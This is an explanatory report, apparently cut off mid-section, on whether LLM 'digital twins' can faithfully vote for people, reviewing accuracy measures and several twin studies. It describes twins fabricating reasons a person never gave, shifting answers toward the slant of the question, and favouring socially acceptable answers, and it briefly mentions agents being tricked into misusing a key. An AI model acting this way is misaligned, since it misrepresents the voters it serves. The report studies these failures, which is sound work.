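# Can an AI digital twin vote for you? The evidence on hallucination, sycophancy and oversimplification

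## What a voting proxy is and how its faithfulness is measured

In this report, a digital twin is a large language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it can use this ability to answer questions or write in the manner of a given speaker. A voting proxy is a digital twin that recommends or casts votes for the person it represents. A person who receives a recommendation still marks the ballot, but a proxy that casts votes may do so on questions the person has never read.

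The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces it from writing on computer simulation in the 1990s to a 2010 NASA definition, which described "ultra-realistic probabilistic simulations" that mirror an air vehicle over its whole life. An engineering twin needs a virtual model of a physical system and a continuous stream of data about that system's state. A car's dashboard meets this standard because it updates from the car's sensors, but a precise three-dimensional model that never updates does not. A language model that holds last year's interview with a voter is closer to the three-dimensional model.

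Annoni and colleagues think the term "digital twin" is misleading when applied to language models, because it gives them the credibility of digital twins in engineering without the measured fidelity. In the most basic sense of "twin" they consider, the model's outputs need only be recognisable as the person's. Ideally, she would agree that she could have said them. They deliberately don't require exact prediction, because people's responses vary with recent conversations and bodily states, and because nobody could usually verify such a prediction.

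That standard is too loose for a ballot, because a voter might recognise both a yes and a no as things she could have said, but only one of them is her vote. A vote is also easier to check than open conversation, because the answer is a mark in a box. A researcher can ask the person a question, withhold the answer from the twin, ask the twin the same question and compare the two answers. Questions that the person has answered but whose answers the twin has not seen are called held-out questions, and most measures of faithfulness rely on them.

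### Why people propose voting proxies

César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed in a TED talk to combine direct democracy with software agents. He called the idea augmented democracy, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) dates it to 2018. Hidalgo began with turnout, citing a median of 67 per cent in presidential elections over thirty years and 24 per cent in a recent New York mayoral election. He then turned to workload. In the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. Citizens voting directly on all of them would face many decisions a week on matters they know little about.

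On the accompanying website, *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo concludes from two experiments in direct participation that people lack time and attention, and that one more communication channel would not help. Decide Madrid let residents decide how to spend public money, 30 million euros in one round, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual has put Senate bills to the public for over a decade, and each bill receives a few thousand votes. In Hidalgo's design, users volunteer their data, pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and inspect how their agent votes. They can then let it vote automatically, require their approval before every vote, or choose something in between.

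He has not made it entirely clear how far he would take this. In the talk, he imagines a senate with as many senators as there are citizens, all of them software. On the website, he rejects handing the democratic process to a senate of digital twins and asks for unofficial, non-binding trials. He also says there that the technology of the time was not ready to produce competent twins, a judgement he made years before current language models.

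Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, addressed the same shortage of attention in a post of 21 February 2026. He regards government by AI as dystopian. He also objects that ordinary delegation concentrates power in a few hands and leaves supporters without influence once they have delegated their votes. He proposes giving each person an AI agent that infers their preferences from their writing, conversations and stated views, and votes accordingly. When unsure, the agent would give the person the context and ask them before voting.

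Hidalgo lets the user decide how often the agent asks. In Buterin's scheme, the agent asks when it is uncertain, so the scheme depends heavily on whether the agent's confidence is actually low in doubtful cases. Human confirmation also has a security purpose. A speaker in *ai with us*, a discussion of civic uses of AI, warns that an agent holding its owner's private key can be tricked online even if the owner only told it to pay for coffee.

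### How developers build a twin

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. The developer writes a description of the person, called a persona, and puts it in the prompt, which is the text the model processes before it answers. A persona may be one line of demographics, a list of earlier survey answers, a full interview transcript or a mix of these. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used a template with age, sex, education, political leaning and place. One participant was described as a liberal 26-year-old man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro. Many people fit a description that short, and anything the model adds to it comes from training text written by or about similar men.

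Years of messages may not fit in a prompt, or the model may overlook the one line that matters. Developers can instead keep the record in a separate store and use retrieval. When a question arrives, software searches the store, usually by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and copies the closest passages into the prompt. The store can also be structured. Gudiño-Rosero built knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, from the legislative records of Swiss members of parliament, one for each topic, and connected them to language models that stood in for those members. Retrieval lets an auditor see exactly which passages the model received, but the search can miss relevant ones. For example, a search for "road charge" might miss a remark about parking fees that would have answered the question.

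To fine-tune a model, a developer assembles many questions with their correct answers and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it reproduces those answers. Gudiño and colleagues used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers had made between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio "Lula" da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. To save computation, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a comparatively small set of parameters, here about 12 per cent. They also presented every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour an option based on its position in the text.

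Half of the volunteers supplied the training data, and the models predicted the other half's choices from the demographic template alone. The experiment therefore tests how well a model predicts policy choices from a demographic description, which is much less than most people would expect from a personal twin. A stricter design would give the model some of a person's own choices and test it on the rest. Fine-tuning a separate model for each volunteer would have been difficult because the data contain only about 33 choices per person.

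### One ballot question, from personal data to a vote

Marta, an invented voter, is 58 and owns a bakery in the centre of a mid-sized city. She is voting on whether the city should charge private vehicles five euros to enter the centre between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on weekdays and spend the proceeds on buses.

Marta's record holds data she gave on purpose, which Hidalgo calls active data. In a questionnaire, she rated cleaner air 6 out of 7 in importance and new local taxes 2 out of 7. In an interview, she said she drives to the wholesale market before dawn and is back at the shop by six. She also said she would gladly pay for better buses, but that nobody should pay extra for driving at an hour when no bus runs. The record could also include passive data, such as her purchases or the newspapers she reads online. She has never said anything about road charges.

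When the question arrives, the software searches the record, ideally finding the questionnaire and the remark about buses. It combines these with the ballot question and an instruction to answer as Marta would on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The model then assigns a probability to each possible answer. The software can choose the most likely answer or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With a random draw, the same twin with the same record may vote differently on two runs. A rule then converts the number into a vote. For example, 5 or more could mean yes, 3 or less could mean no, and 4 could make the proxy abstain or ask Marta. The proxy submits the vote or shows it to Marta, and any correction she makes is added to the record.

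People other than Marta made several choices that could decide her vote. A designer chose the cut-off, and an official probably wrote the summary of the measure. If the search returns her rating of local taxes but not her remark about buses, the most likely answer may well change from yes to no.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and oversimplification

Suppose the twin votes no and gives as the reason that Marta's delivery costs doubled last year, but the record doesn't mention delivery costs. This is a preference hallucination, meaning a position or reason that the twin attributes to a person as if it were known, without support in the record. It is a hallucination even if Marta would have voted no, and a checker can find it by looking for the stated reason in the record. If the twin had instead reported that the record contains nothing on road charges and that "no" was a guess made with 55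 per cent confidence, a wrong vote would have been an ordinary error.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what it takes the user to want or believe. The definition needs some care for a twin, because its job is to follow the user's views. Marta's concern for clean air is evidence about her vote and should affect the answer. But suppose the twin returns a yes when she asks why she would support the charge, and a no when she asks why she would oppose it. Her record is the same both times, and only the slant of the question has changed. A researcher can test for this by keeping the record fixed and varying cues such as the question's slant. Some cases will remain arguable, since a passing remark can be both a cue and real evidence.

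Oversimplification replaces a person's particular views with a group stereotype, an average or a single ideological position. One twin might read that Marta owns a bakery and drives to work, then vote no on the grounds that shopkeepers dislike road charges. Another might take her 6 out of 7 for clean air and vote yes on every environmental measure. Marta's actual position depends on the details of the scheme. The charge begins at seven, she is in the centre by six, and the money goes to the buses, so she would probably vote yes. She would probably vote no if the charge applied around the clock, but a twin relying on a stereotype would vote the same way on both versions.

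A single wrong "no" vote could come from any of these failures, or from two together, as when a stereotype produces the vote and the model then invents a delivery bill to justify it. Counting wrong votes does not show which failure caused them, and the remedies differ. For example, a better record does little for a twin whose votes change with the wording of the question.

### Delegates, trustees and the meaning of "preference"

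A twin can act as a delegate, which votes as the person would, or as a trustee, which votes for what it judges to be in the person's interest. Suppose Marta has misread the charge's hours and would vote no out of annoyance. As her delegate, the twin should vote no. As her trustee, it could vote yes, on the grounds that the charge costs her nothing and pays for buses she wants. The twin is working properly in either case, provided that Marta chose its role.

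Hidalgo's twin is a delegate, since its task is to predict how the user would vote on a bill. Yet he also writes that most people are unprepared for complex political decisions, and that some laws require expert knowledge while others must reflect personal values. Anyone who accepts this has some reason to prefer a trustee, at least on technical bills. But comparing a proxy's votes with the user's own answers is a valid test only for a delegate. When a trustee's vote differs from those answers, it may be a mistake or it may serve the user better, and telling which requires an independent account of the user's interests. A developer who doesn't specify the proxy's role can therefore excuse any mismatch as good judgement.

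Even for a delegate, "what Marta prefers" can mean her answer on a given day, her stable attitude or her considered judgement. She might rate the charge 3 on a Tuesday and 5 three weeks later, and her answers might average 4 over many such occasions. After an evening reading the official leaflet, she might notice the hours and settle on 6. A rating of 4 from her twin would match her stable attitude exactly, but not Tuesday's answer or her considered judgement.

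Researchers usually judge a proxy against the answers people express, largely because they can collect such answers. Gudiño-Rosero also uses expressed preferences as the standard for a personal twin. A principled argument for this standard is that an election counts the vote a person casts on the day, however hastily, so a delegate should match that vote. The argument for using considered judgement instead is strongest when a vote follows public debate, because a record made before the debate cannot include what the person learned from it. Hidalgo hopes that predicted votes would start such debates, and he asks whether stated preferences should expire.

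### The measures

The plainest measure is exact agreement:

exact agreement = number of identical answers ÷ number of answers compared

It suits yes-or-no ballots. On a longer scale it is harsh, because it treats a twin that says 5 when the person says 6 no better than one that says 1. Many scales therefore call for a measure that gives credit for closeness:

distance-based accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

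The absolute deviation is the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, regardless of direction. The range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest, which is 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the only possible answers are no and yes, coded 0 and 1, the two formulas give the same number.

People do not agree perfectly with themselves either. Test-retest agreement records how often they give the same answer when someone asks them the same question again some weeks later, and many researchers divide by it:

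normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest agreement

A twin that matches 70 per cent of answers, for a person who repeats 80 per cent of them, has a normalised accuracy of 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.88. The aim of the adjustment is fair, since no twin can predict random changes in a person's answers. But the result can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage of the best achievable score, though readers easily take it for one. If Marta says yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A twin that always says yes matches her 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18. A coin toss scores 0.50 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.74.

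The denominator also has to measure how consistent individuals are. Gudiño and colleagues estimate a test-retest reliability of 95.38 per cent for their Brazilian data, but that figure is for the aggregate preferences of the whole sample, which can stay stable even when individuals change their answers. Whatever the denominator, a proxy that picks the wrong side on 30 per cent of ballots still casts all of those wrong votes, even if the voter is inconsistent too.

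Correlation answers a different question: do the twin's answers rise and fall with the person's? With h for the human answers, t for the twin's answers, and h̄ and t̄ for their means, the usual coefficient is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) ÷ √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. Researchers can compute it for one person across questions, or for one question across people, and the two results can differ greatly.

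A high correlation across questions may show only that the model has learned which policies are popular, because most people like and dislike policies in roughly the same pattern. Marta answers four questions with 6, 2, 5 and 3, and the average human answers to those questions (the item means) are 6, 3, 5 and 2. A twin that simply returned the item means would correlate with her at 0.90, even though it had no information about her.

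Correlation across people within one question removes that advantage, because everyone is answering the same question. A set of twins scores well only if it gives higher answers for the people who favour the charge more. This correlation is therefore the better of the two measures for judging whether a twin represents an individual.

### Three people and three sets of twins

An example shows how far the measures can diverge. Three people rate the road charge 2, 4 and 6 on the scale from 1 to 7. Three systems each produce a twin of each person.

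| Answers | Exact agreement | Distance-based accuracy | Correlation across people | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 2, 4, 6 | | | | 4 |
| Twins: 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 0.78 | undefined | 4 |
| Twins: 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Twins: 4, 6, 2 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.50 | 4 |

The twins that answer 4, 4, 4 miss by 2, 0 and 2 points, a mean deviation of 1.33, so their score is 1 − 1.33 ÷ 6 = 0.78. Their answers contain no individual information, since anyone who knew the average could have produced them, yet this is the only set with an exact match. Their correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero when the twins do not vary. A researcher then has to decide whether to count the question as zero or drop it, which makes the system look better.

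The set 3, 5, 7 is off by one point for each person and scores 1 − 1 ÷ 6, or 0.83. It ranks all three people correctly and reproduces the distances between them. Yet its distance-based accuracy is only 0.05 higher than that of the uninformative set, a difference that a reader of a results table could easily miss.

The last set, 4, 6, 2, contains the same numbers as the human answers, so it has the same mean, 4, and the same spread. A pollster interested only in the distribution would see no error. But each answer is matched to the wrong person, so the deviations are 2, 2 and 4, the mean deviation is 2.67, and the accuracy falls to 0.56.

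With the cut-offs from Marta's ballot, the three people's ratings convert to one no, one abstention and one yes, which is a tie. The set 3, 5, 7, which did best on distance-based accuracy and on correlation, produces one no and two yeses, so the charge passes. The set 4, 6, 2 produces the correct tie but gets every voter wrong. Because a uniform lean of one point can change the result of a ballot while barely affecting the correlation, a study of voting proxies should report the direction of errors as well as their size.

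### What to compare a score with

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score of a simpler method. If human answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7, a system that always answers 4 has a distance-based accuracy of 0.71, and one that guesses at random has 0.62. If the answers cluster around the middle, always answering 4 scores even higher. On a yes-or-no question where 70 per cent of the city votes yes, a proxy that votes yes for everybody is right 70 per cent of the time.

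Gudiño and colleagues used a more demanding comparison by testing their models against a "bundle rule", which predicts that a left-wing participant always picks the proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative always picks the one from Bolsonaro's. The models tended to do better. Hidalgo describes a similar thought experiment in which every twin merely copies the votes of its owner's elected representative, which would reproduce the present system. Such a twin is a sensible baseline for any proposed proxy, because a voter who already has a representative gains in faithfulness only if the proxy matches her views more often than the representative does.

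Accuracy also needs to be measured for each group, not just averaged over all participants. In the Brazilian experiment, all six fine-tuned models predicted college-educated participants more accurately than the others. A proxy with that flaw would represent some voters better than others.

For an agent that asks when unsure, the remaining property to measure is calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence will be right. Suppose Marta's proxy faces 100 ballot questions. It asks her about the 40 on which its confidence is below 80 per cent and votes on the other 60 with a stated confidence of 90 per cent. If it is well calibrated, about 6 of those 60 votes will be wrong. If it is right on only 70 per cent of them, 18 will be wrong, and it will not have asked her about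 any of those 18 before voting.

A well-calibrated proxy can still be useless. In the city where 70 per cent vote yes, a proxy could answer "yes, 70 per cent" for every resident and be perfectly calibrated while using no information about any individual. If it asked residents whenever its confidence was below 80 per cent, it would ask them about every vote and save them no attention. A trial of Buterin's kind of agent would have to report both how often the agent asks and how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask.

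## Experiments that compare twins with the people they copy

Two research groups have each built twins of more than a thousand real people and compared each twin's answers with those of the person it copies. The group based mainly at Stanford reports that its twins come fairly close to matching people's answers as consistently as people match their own when asked again, while the group based mainly at Columbia reports twins that barely beat a model given no information about the person. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the questions the researchers asked and the information the twins already had, and a ballot question could resemble either group's test.

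### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In a November 2026 revision, they rebuilt every twin with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic.

Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read out 99 scripted questions and generated about 82 follow-ups. The script came from the American Voices Project, whose designers had no part in this experiment, so the questions weren't written to suit the later test. It starts with the participant's life story, then covers family, work, policing, politics, health and money. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average.

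The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how closely each person's two sets of responses agreed.

The researchers made five kinds of twin. The demographic twin received a short description of the participant's ideology, party, race, gender and age. The persona twin received a paragraph that the participant had written about themselves. The other three received the interview transcript, the participant's survey answers, or both. Each prompt contained the twin's information, up to four questions, and an instruction to predict how the participant had answered. If a twin received survey answers, the researchers first removed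 the ones it was about to predict.

Another problem was that the interview asked some of the survey's questions almost word for word, including whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Park and colleagues therefore used a language model and then human checks to screen all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions, and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions. If they had kept those questions, the interview twins would have scored 72.4 per cent instead of 69.4.

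The table gives exact agreement on the remaining 150 questions. The last two columns are calculated from these rounded averages, so they can differ slightly from the normalised figures in the paper.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy (%) | Divided by retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | 0.44 | – |
| Sample's commonest answer | 59.3 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Persona twin | 59.7 | 0.75 | 2% |
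| Demographic twin | 60.4 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey twin | 69.3 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview twin | 69.4 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Combined twin | 72.8 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model, combined record | 75.2 | 0.95 | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5 | 1.00 | 100% |

The demographic twins did barely better than a system that gives everyone the sample's most common answer, which is a warning for any voting proxy built from a profile. A paragraph in the person's own words (the persona twin) did not help either. The interview and the survey each added about nine points to the demographic score, and together they added twelve. The combined twin was the most accurate in every section of the survey. The researchers had filed a plan in advance (preregistered) to test only the demographic, persona and interview twins, and they added the survey and combined twins later.

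Shorter interviews would have worked nearly as well. In an exploratory test, the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, and the interview twins still scored 67.1 per cent. Twins given bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7 per cent, so the gain came mostly from the content of the interviews rather than the wording.

A proxy votes some time after its owner has supplied the record, so the participants' second set of answers is arguably the fairer target. The combined twins scored 70.7 per cent against that set. The survey twins scored 67.7 per cent, down from 69.3 per cent against the first set, while the interview twins lost only about one point. One likely reason for the survey twins' larger drop is that the first set came from the same sitting as the answers in their record, so both reflected the person's mood that day.

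The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights anyone can download. With the combined record in its prompt and no further training, it scored 69.0 per cent. Park and colleagues then trained it on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions, which raised the score to 75.2 per cent. The same training with demographics alone gave 62.2 per cent, and that version is closer to what Gudiño and colleagues did with their Brazilian volunteers. This training requires other people's answers to the same question, so a city with a new ballot measure would have to poll some residents before it could train a model to vote for the rest.

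### Why the baseline matters

Dividing by test-retest agreement raises every score in the table. A system that always gives the most common answer has a normalised accuracy of 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or about 0.75. The useful baseline for the combined twin's score of "92 per cent as accurate as the person" is therefore about 75 per cent rather than zero.

It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between that baseline and the retest a twin covers:

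share of gap closed = (twin's accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (retest agreement − baseline accuracy)

For the combined twin, this is (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2, or about two thirds. That is a strong result for a model that had never seen other participants' answers to these questions, but the twin still gets about 27 in every 100 answers wrong. The comparison with a ballot is rough. Random guessing gets 35 per cent right, which implies that the survey's questions typically have more than two options, and a yes-or-no question would be easier for both the twin and the baseline.

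The 2024 version of the paper became known for reporting a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, for interview twins built with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the revision, which leaves out the overlapping questions, the GPT-4o interview twins match 65.6 per cent of answers and have a normalised accuracy of 83 per cent. By the calculation above, though, they close only about 31 per cent of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency.

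### Personality and games

The personality questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues correlated each twin's five trait scores with its owner's five scores and averaged the correlations across participants. The average was 0.73 for demographic twins, 0.86 for combined twins and 0.95 for the participants themselves when they retook the questionnaire.

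The correlation of 0.73 is calculated within each person, so it may largely reflect the similar shape of most people's trait profiles. The size of the errors suggests that it does. On the scale from 1 to 5, the demographic twins had an average error of 0.65 points, exactly the error from assigning everyone the sample's mean. The average error was 0.47 for the combined twins and 0.30 for the retest, so the richer record added information about individuals. Fine-tuning did not help here, with a correlation of 0.84.

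The twins did worse on the games. In one, each of four players receives four dollars and decides how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers double and divide equally. With choices rescaled to run from 0 to 1, demographic twins were off by 0.27 and combined twins by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. On the retest, participants' own choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The fine-tuned model came closer than the other twins, at 0.24, but only by giving nearly everybody the same answer.

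Two hours of interviews and a long questionnaire therefore gave the model no useful information about how a person would trade their own money against other people's. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values hold up under incentives. A vote on a tax or a road charge partly resembles these games, but a single ballot rarely decides what the voter pays, so the games are only a weak guide to how someone would vote.

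Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in such twins. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, which develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. They say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company existed, but the revision, including the results with Opus 5.5, came after. The code and aggregate results are public, and other researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers and the twins' answers. The interviews are private, so outsiders can check the scoring more easily than they can rebuild the interview twins.

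### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder task. Their paper appeared in *Science Advances* in September 2026, and they declare no competing interests. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions in four sessions totalling about two and a half hours. More than half the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and willingness to buy products at given prices.

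Twin-2K-500 had already reported that its twins matched held-out answers with 72 per cent accuracy, or 88 per cent after normalisation. Peng and colleagues point out that this first test did not compare them with twins built from demographics alone. Several of the people who built the dataset also worked on the larger study that produced the critical results.

For that study, the researchers invited the same people back between April and June 2025 and asked them new questions in 19 preregistered studies. In all, 1,784 people took part. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share a news story, interest in a particular job, and support for government regulation of fees. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each received its owner's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and then the same version of the survey its owner had seen.

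The full twins, which had hundreds of answers beyond demographics, scored 0.748 on distance-based accuracy. Twins with only the 14 demographic answers scored 0.746, a difference well within chance. An "empty persona", meaning the model with no information about the person, scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The empty persona therefore accounts for 0.105 of the full twins' 0.119 advantage over random answers.

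Correlation across people, which the item mean cannot inflate, gave somewhat better results. It averaged 0.20 for full twins, 0.15 for demographic twins and 0.08 for the empty persona. The last figure isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the wording affected the model's answers. The full twins' correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the record does help to rank people. But 0.20 is low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

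On one outcome, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, adding the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became better at ranking people by how in control they felt, but their answers were still about as far from people's actual ratings. The researchers conclude similarly that, on policy questions, twins have a modest ability to rank people by how receptive they are but are hardly better than the bare model at predicting whether a given person will agree. Voting for someone on a yes-or-no ballot requires predicting whether that person will agree.

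Peng and colleagues also tested whether other models would do better. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None did significantly better. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on millions of human choices in psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1. The best results, an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) set to zero.

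In a regression across all the outcomes, correlations between the twins' answers and people's were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than another. When there was a more acceptable answer, the twins tended to give it more often than people did. The analysis was exploratory, and the political result is the weaker of the two because it rests on only 12 outcomes, compared with 55 for social acceptability. Both results would be a problem for a twin that votes on someone's behalf. A secret ballot lets people vote for things they would not defend in front of others, and a twin that favors socially acceptable answers would misrepresent those voters in particular.

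A weak result could mean that the model uses the record badly or that the record contains little useful information. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, separately on each of 106 outcomes. They used the same records together with real answers from up to 650 participants. Even with those answers to learn from, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. So the records contained rather little information about these outcomes, and a better language model could have extracted only a limited amount from them.

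In the same comparison, the full twins matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people's answers and the accuracy of one trained on about 75. A city that could poll a few hundred residents on a measure could therefore use an ordinary statistical model to predict the other residents' answers about as well as twins would, at least on questions like these.

### Twins from an existing German panel

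*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from survey data collected for other purposes. The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed households since 1984, and its 2023 wave provided 949 usable questions per person. The researchers held out 183 of these at random and used the rest as the record. The data licence rules out closed commercial models, so they ran three fairly small open ones, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, in many configurations.

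Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8 per cent, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.59. The study's scoring gives credit for close answers on scales and numbers but requires an exact match on categories, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with that in either of the other studies. The correlation is defined the same way as Peng and colleagues' 0.20 and is almost three times as high.

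They also ran an empty persona with one configuration of Qwen 3. It scored about 65 per cent, compared with 70.6 for the demographic twin and 76.2 for the full twin. The full record therefore raised the score by nearly 11 points over no information, whereas Peng and colleagues had found a gain of 1.4. The correlation rose from 0.27 for the demographic twin to 0.50 for the full twin.

Including more questions in the record improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. Three quarters of the record gave most of the benefit, and choosing the questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing at random. With the full record, raw questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary in all three models, by less than half a point in one Qwen 3 configuration and by almost ten points in one with Ministral 3. Peng and colleagues, using a larger model, had found that a summary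 one tenth as long did about as well as the full record.

The German result shows that the low scores at Columbia don't reflect a general limit on twins. It is much weaker evidence about votes, because the held-out questions deal largely with migration, housing, employment and income, and only about seven of the 183 fall under attitudes, values and personality. Many other facts about someone's life are easier to predict from their rent, job and household size than their opinion of a road charge is.

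### Why the results differ

The headline correlations measure different things. Park and colleagues calculated their 0.86 for personality across traits within one person, while Peng and colleagues calculated their 0.20 across people within one question. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because a random guess scores 35 per cent by exact agreement in one study and 62.9 per cent by distance in the other. The higher baseline leaves less room for a twin to do better than chance. But differences in scoring can't be the main explanation for the gap between the studies' results, because Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated correlations in the same way as Peng and colleagues and got far higher values.

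Researchers have tested the choice of model more thoroughly than any other explanation. With GPT-4o, Park and colleagues' demographic twins scored 56.2 per cent and their combined twins 68.3 per cent. With Opus 5.5, the scores were 60.4 and 72.8 per cent. The newer model raised both scores by about four points, and adding the personal record still improved the score by about twelve. Peng and colleagues also found that changing models made little difference, and the small open models in the German study did well. Nobody has yet tested Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions.

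The interview does not seem to be decisive either. Park and colleagues' survey twins did as well as their interview twins, so the Columbia twins did not fail simply because they lacked an interview. The topics of the survey answers probably mattered more. Park and colleagues also trained a decision-tree model on demographics and the other survey answers, and it reached 72.6 per cent, level with the combined twin. In both experiments, a conventional model with a similar record and enough training data scored not far from the language model. Both kinds of model did well at Stanford and poorly at Columbia, which suggests that much of the difference between the experiments comes from how much the records reveal about the test questions.

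The records given to the survey twins at Stanford often revealed the answers they had to predict. For example, a twin predicting whether a person thought sex before marriage was wrong could see what that person had said about sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. In a sample of 200 participants, Opus 5.5 judged that the rest of a person's survey answers stated or implied the answer to 55 per cent of the test questions. It judged that the interviews did so for 41 per cent, including about 10 per cent where the person had stated the answer outright. These figures are approximate because Opus 5.5 was judging material it had also used to make its predictions.

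Even so, they are consistent with the results. The interview twins had their largest advantage over the survey twins on the questions that interviews most often answered outright. In the games, the interviews offered any basis for a prediction in only 5.5 per cent of cases, and they brought no improvement. Because this comparison holds the people, the transcripts and the model constant, it is better evidence that closeness matters than any contrast between separate studies. It isn't conclusive, because games with money at stake differ from survey questions in other ways too.

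The interview script includes several minutes on politics, but the answers to questions about political attitudes and votes appeared explicitly in the interviews only 2 per cent of the time, and explicitly or by implication 26 per cent of the time. The survey twins did better than the interview twins on the attitude sections. For a voting proxy, pointed questions about policy may be more useful than a long conversation about the owner's life.

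The survey's familiarity could also favour the Stanford twins. The General Social Survey is decades old and much analysed, so a model has probably learned from its training text how Americans tend to answer it and which answers go together. It can't have learned these participants' own answers from that text, since the researchers have not released them publicly. Knowing the usual answers would mostly help all the twins equally, but knowing which answers go together could help twins with richer records more. Nobody has measured how much more.

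Peng and colleagues have some evidence that familiarity changes how a model responds. When they ran a well-known experiment on whether people stick with a preset choice about organ donation, the twins showed a strong effect and the participants showed none. In a less familiar version about green energy, the participants showed the effect and the twins did not. These results are group averages, so they don't show whether novelty makes a twin worse at predicting its owner. Most of the Columbia questions were both new and far from anything in the record, which makes it hard to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of distance.

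The wording of a ballot measure is nearly always new, but the designer partly controls how closely the voter's record relates to it. When predicting Marta's vote on the road charge, a proxy that has her views on parking fees and bus fares is in a similar situation to the Stanford survey twins, while one whose data includes only her extraversion score and which detergent she buys is closer to a Columbia twin. The designer can improve the proxy by asking residents several questions closely related to each measure. Answering them takes up some of the attention the proxy was supposed to save, and at some point it would be simpler to ask residents about the measure itself.

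## Oversimplification: how much of the individual the twin keeps

A twin that gets three quarters of its owner's answers right may have captured something about her, or the model may only have learned how people usually answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these two explanations in four public datasets, including both from Columbia, and found that much of the accuracy comes from knowing how people usually answer. They also reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate it would be to predict the average answer for everyone. One of the six was the first version of the Stanford study, whose revision includes such a comparison.

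### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues split each answer three times:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

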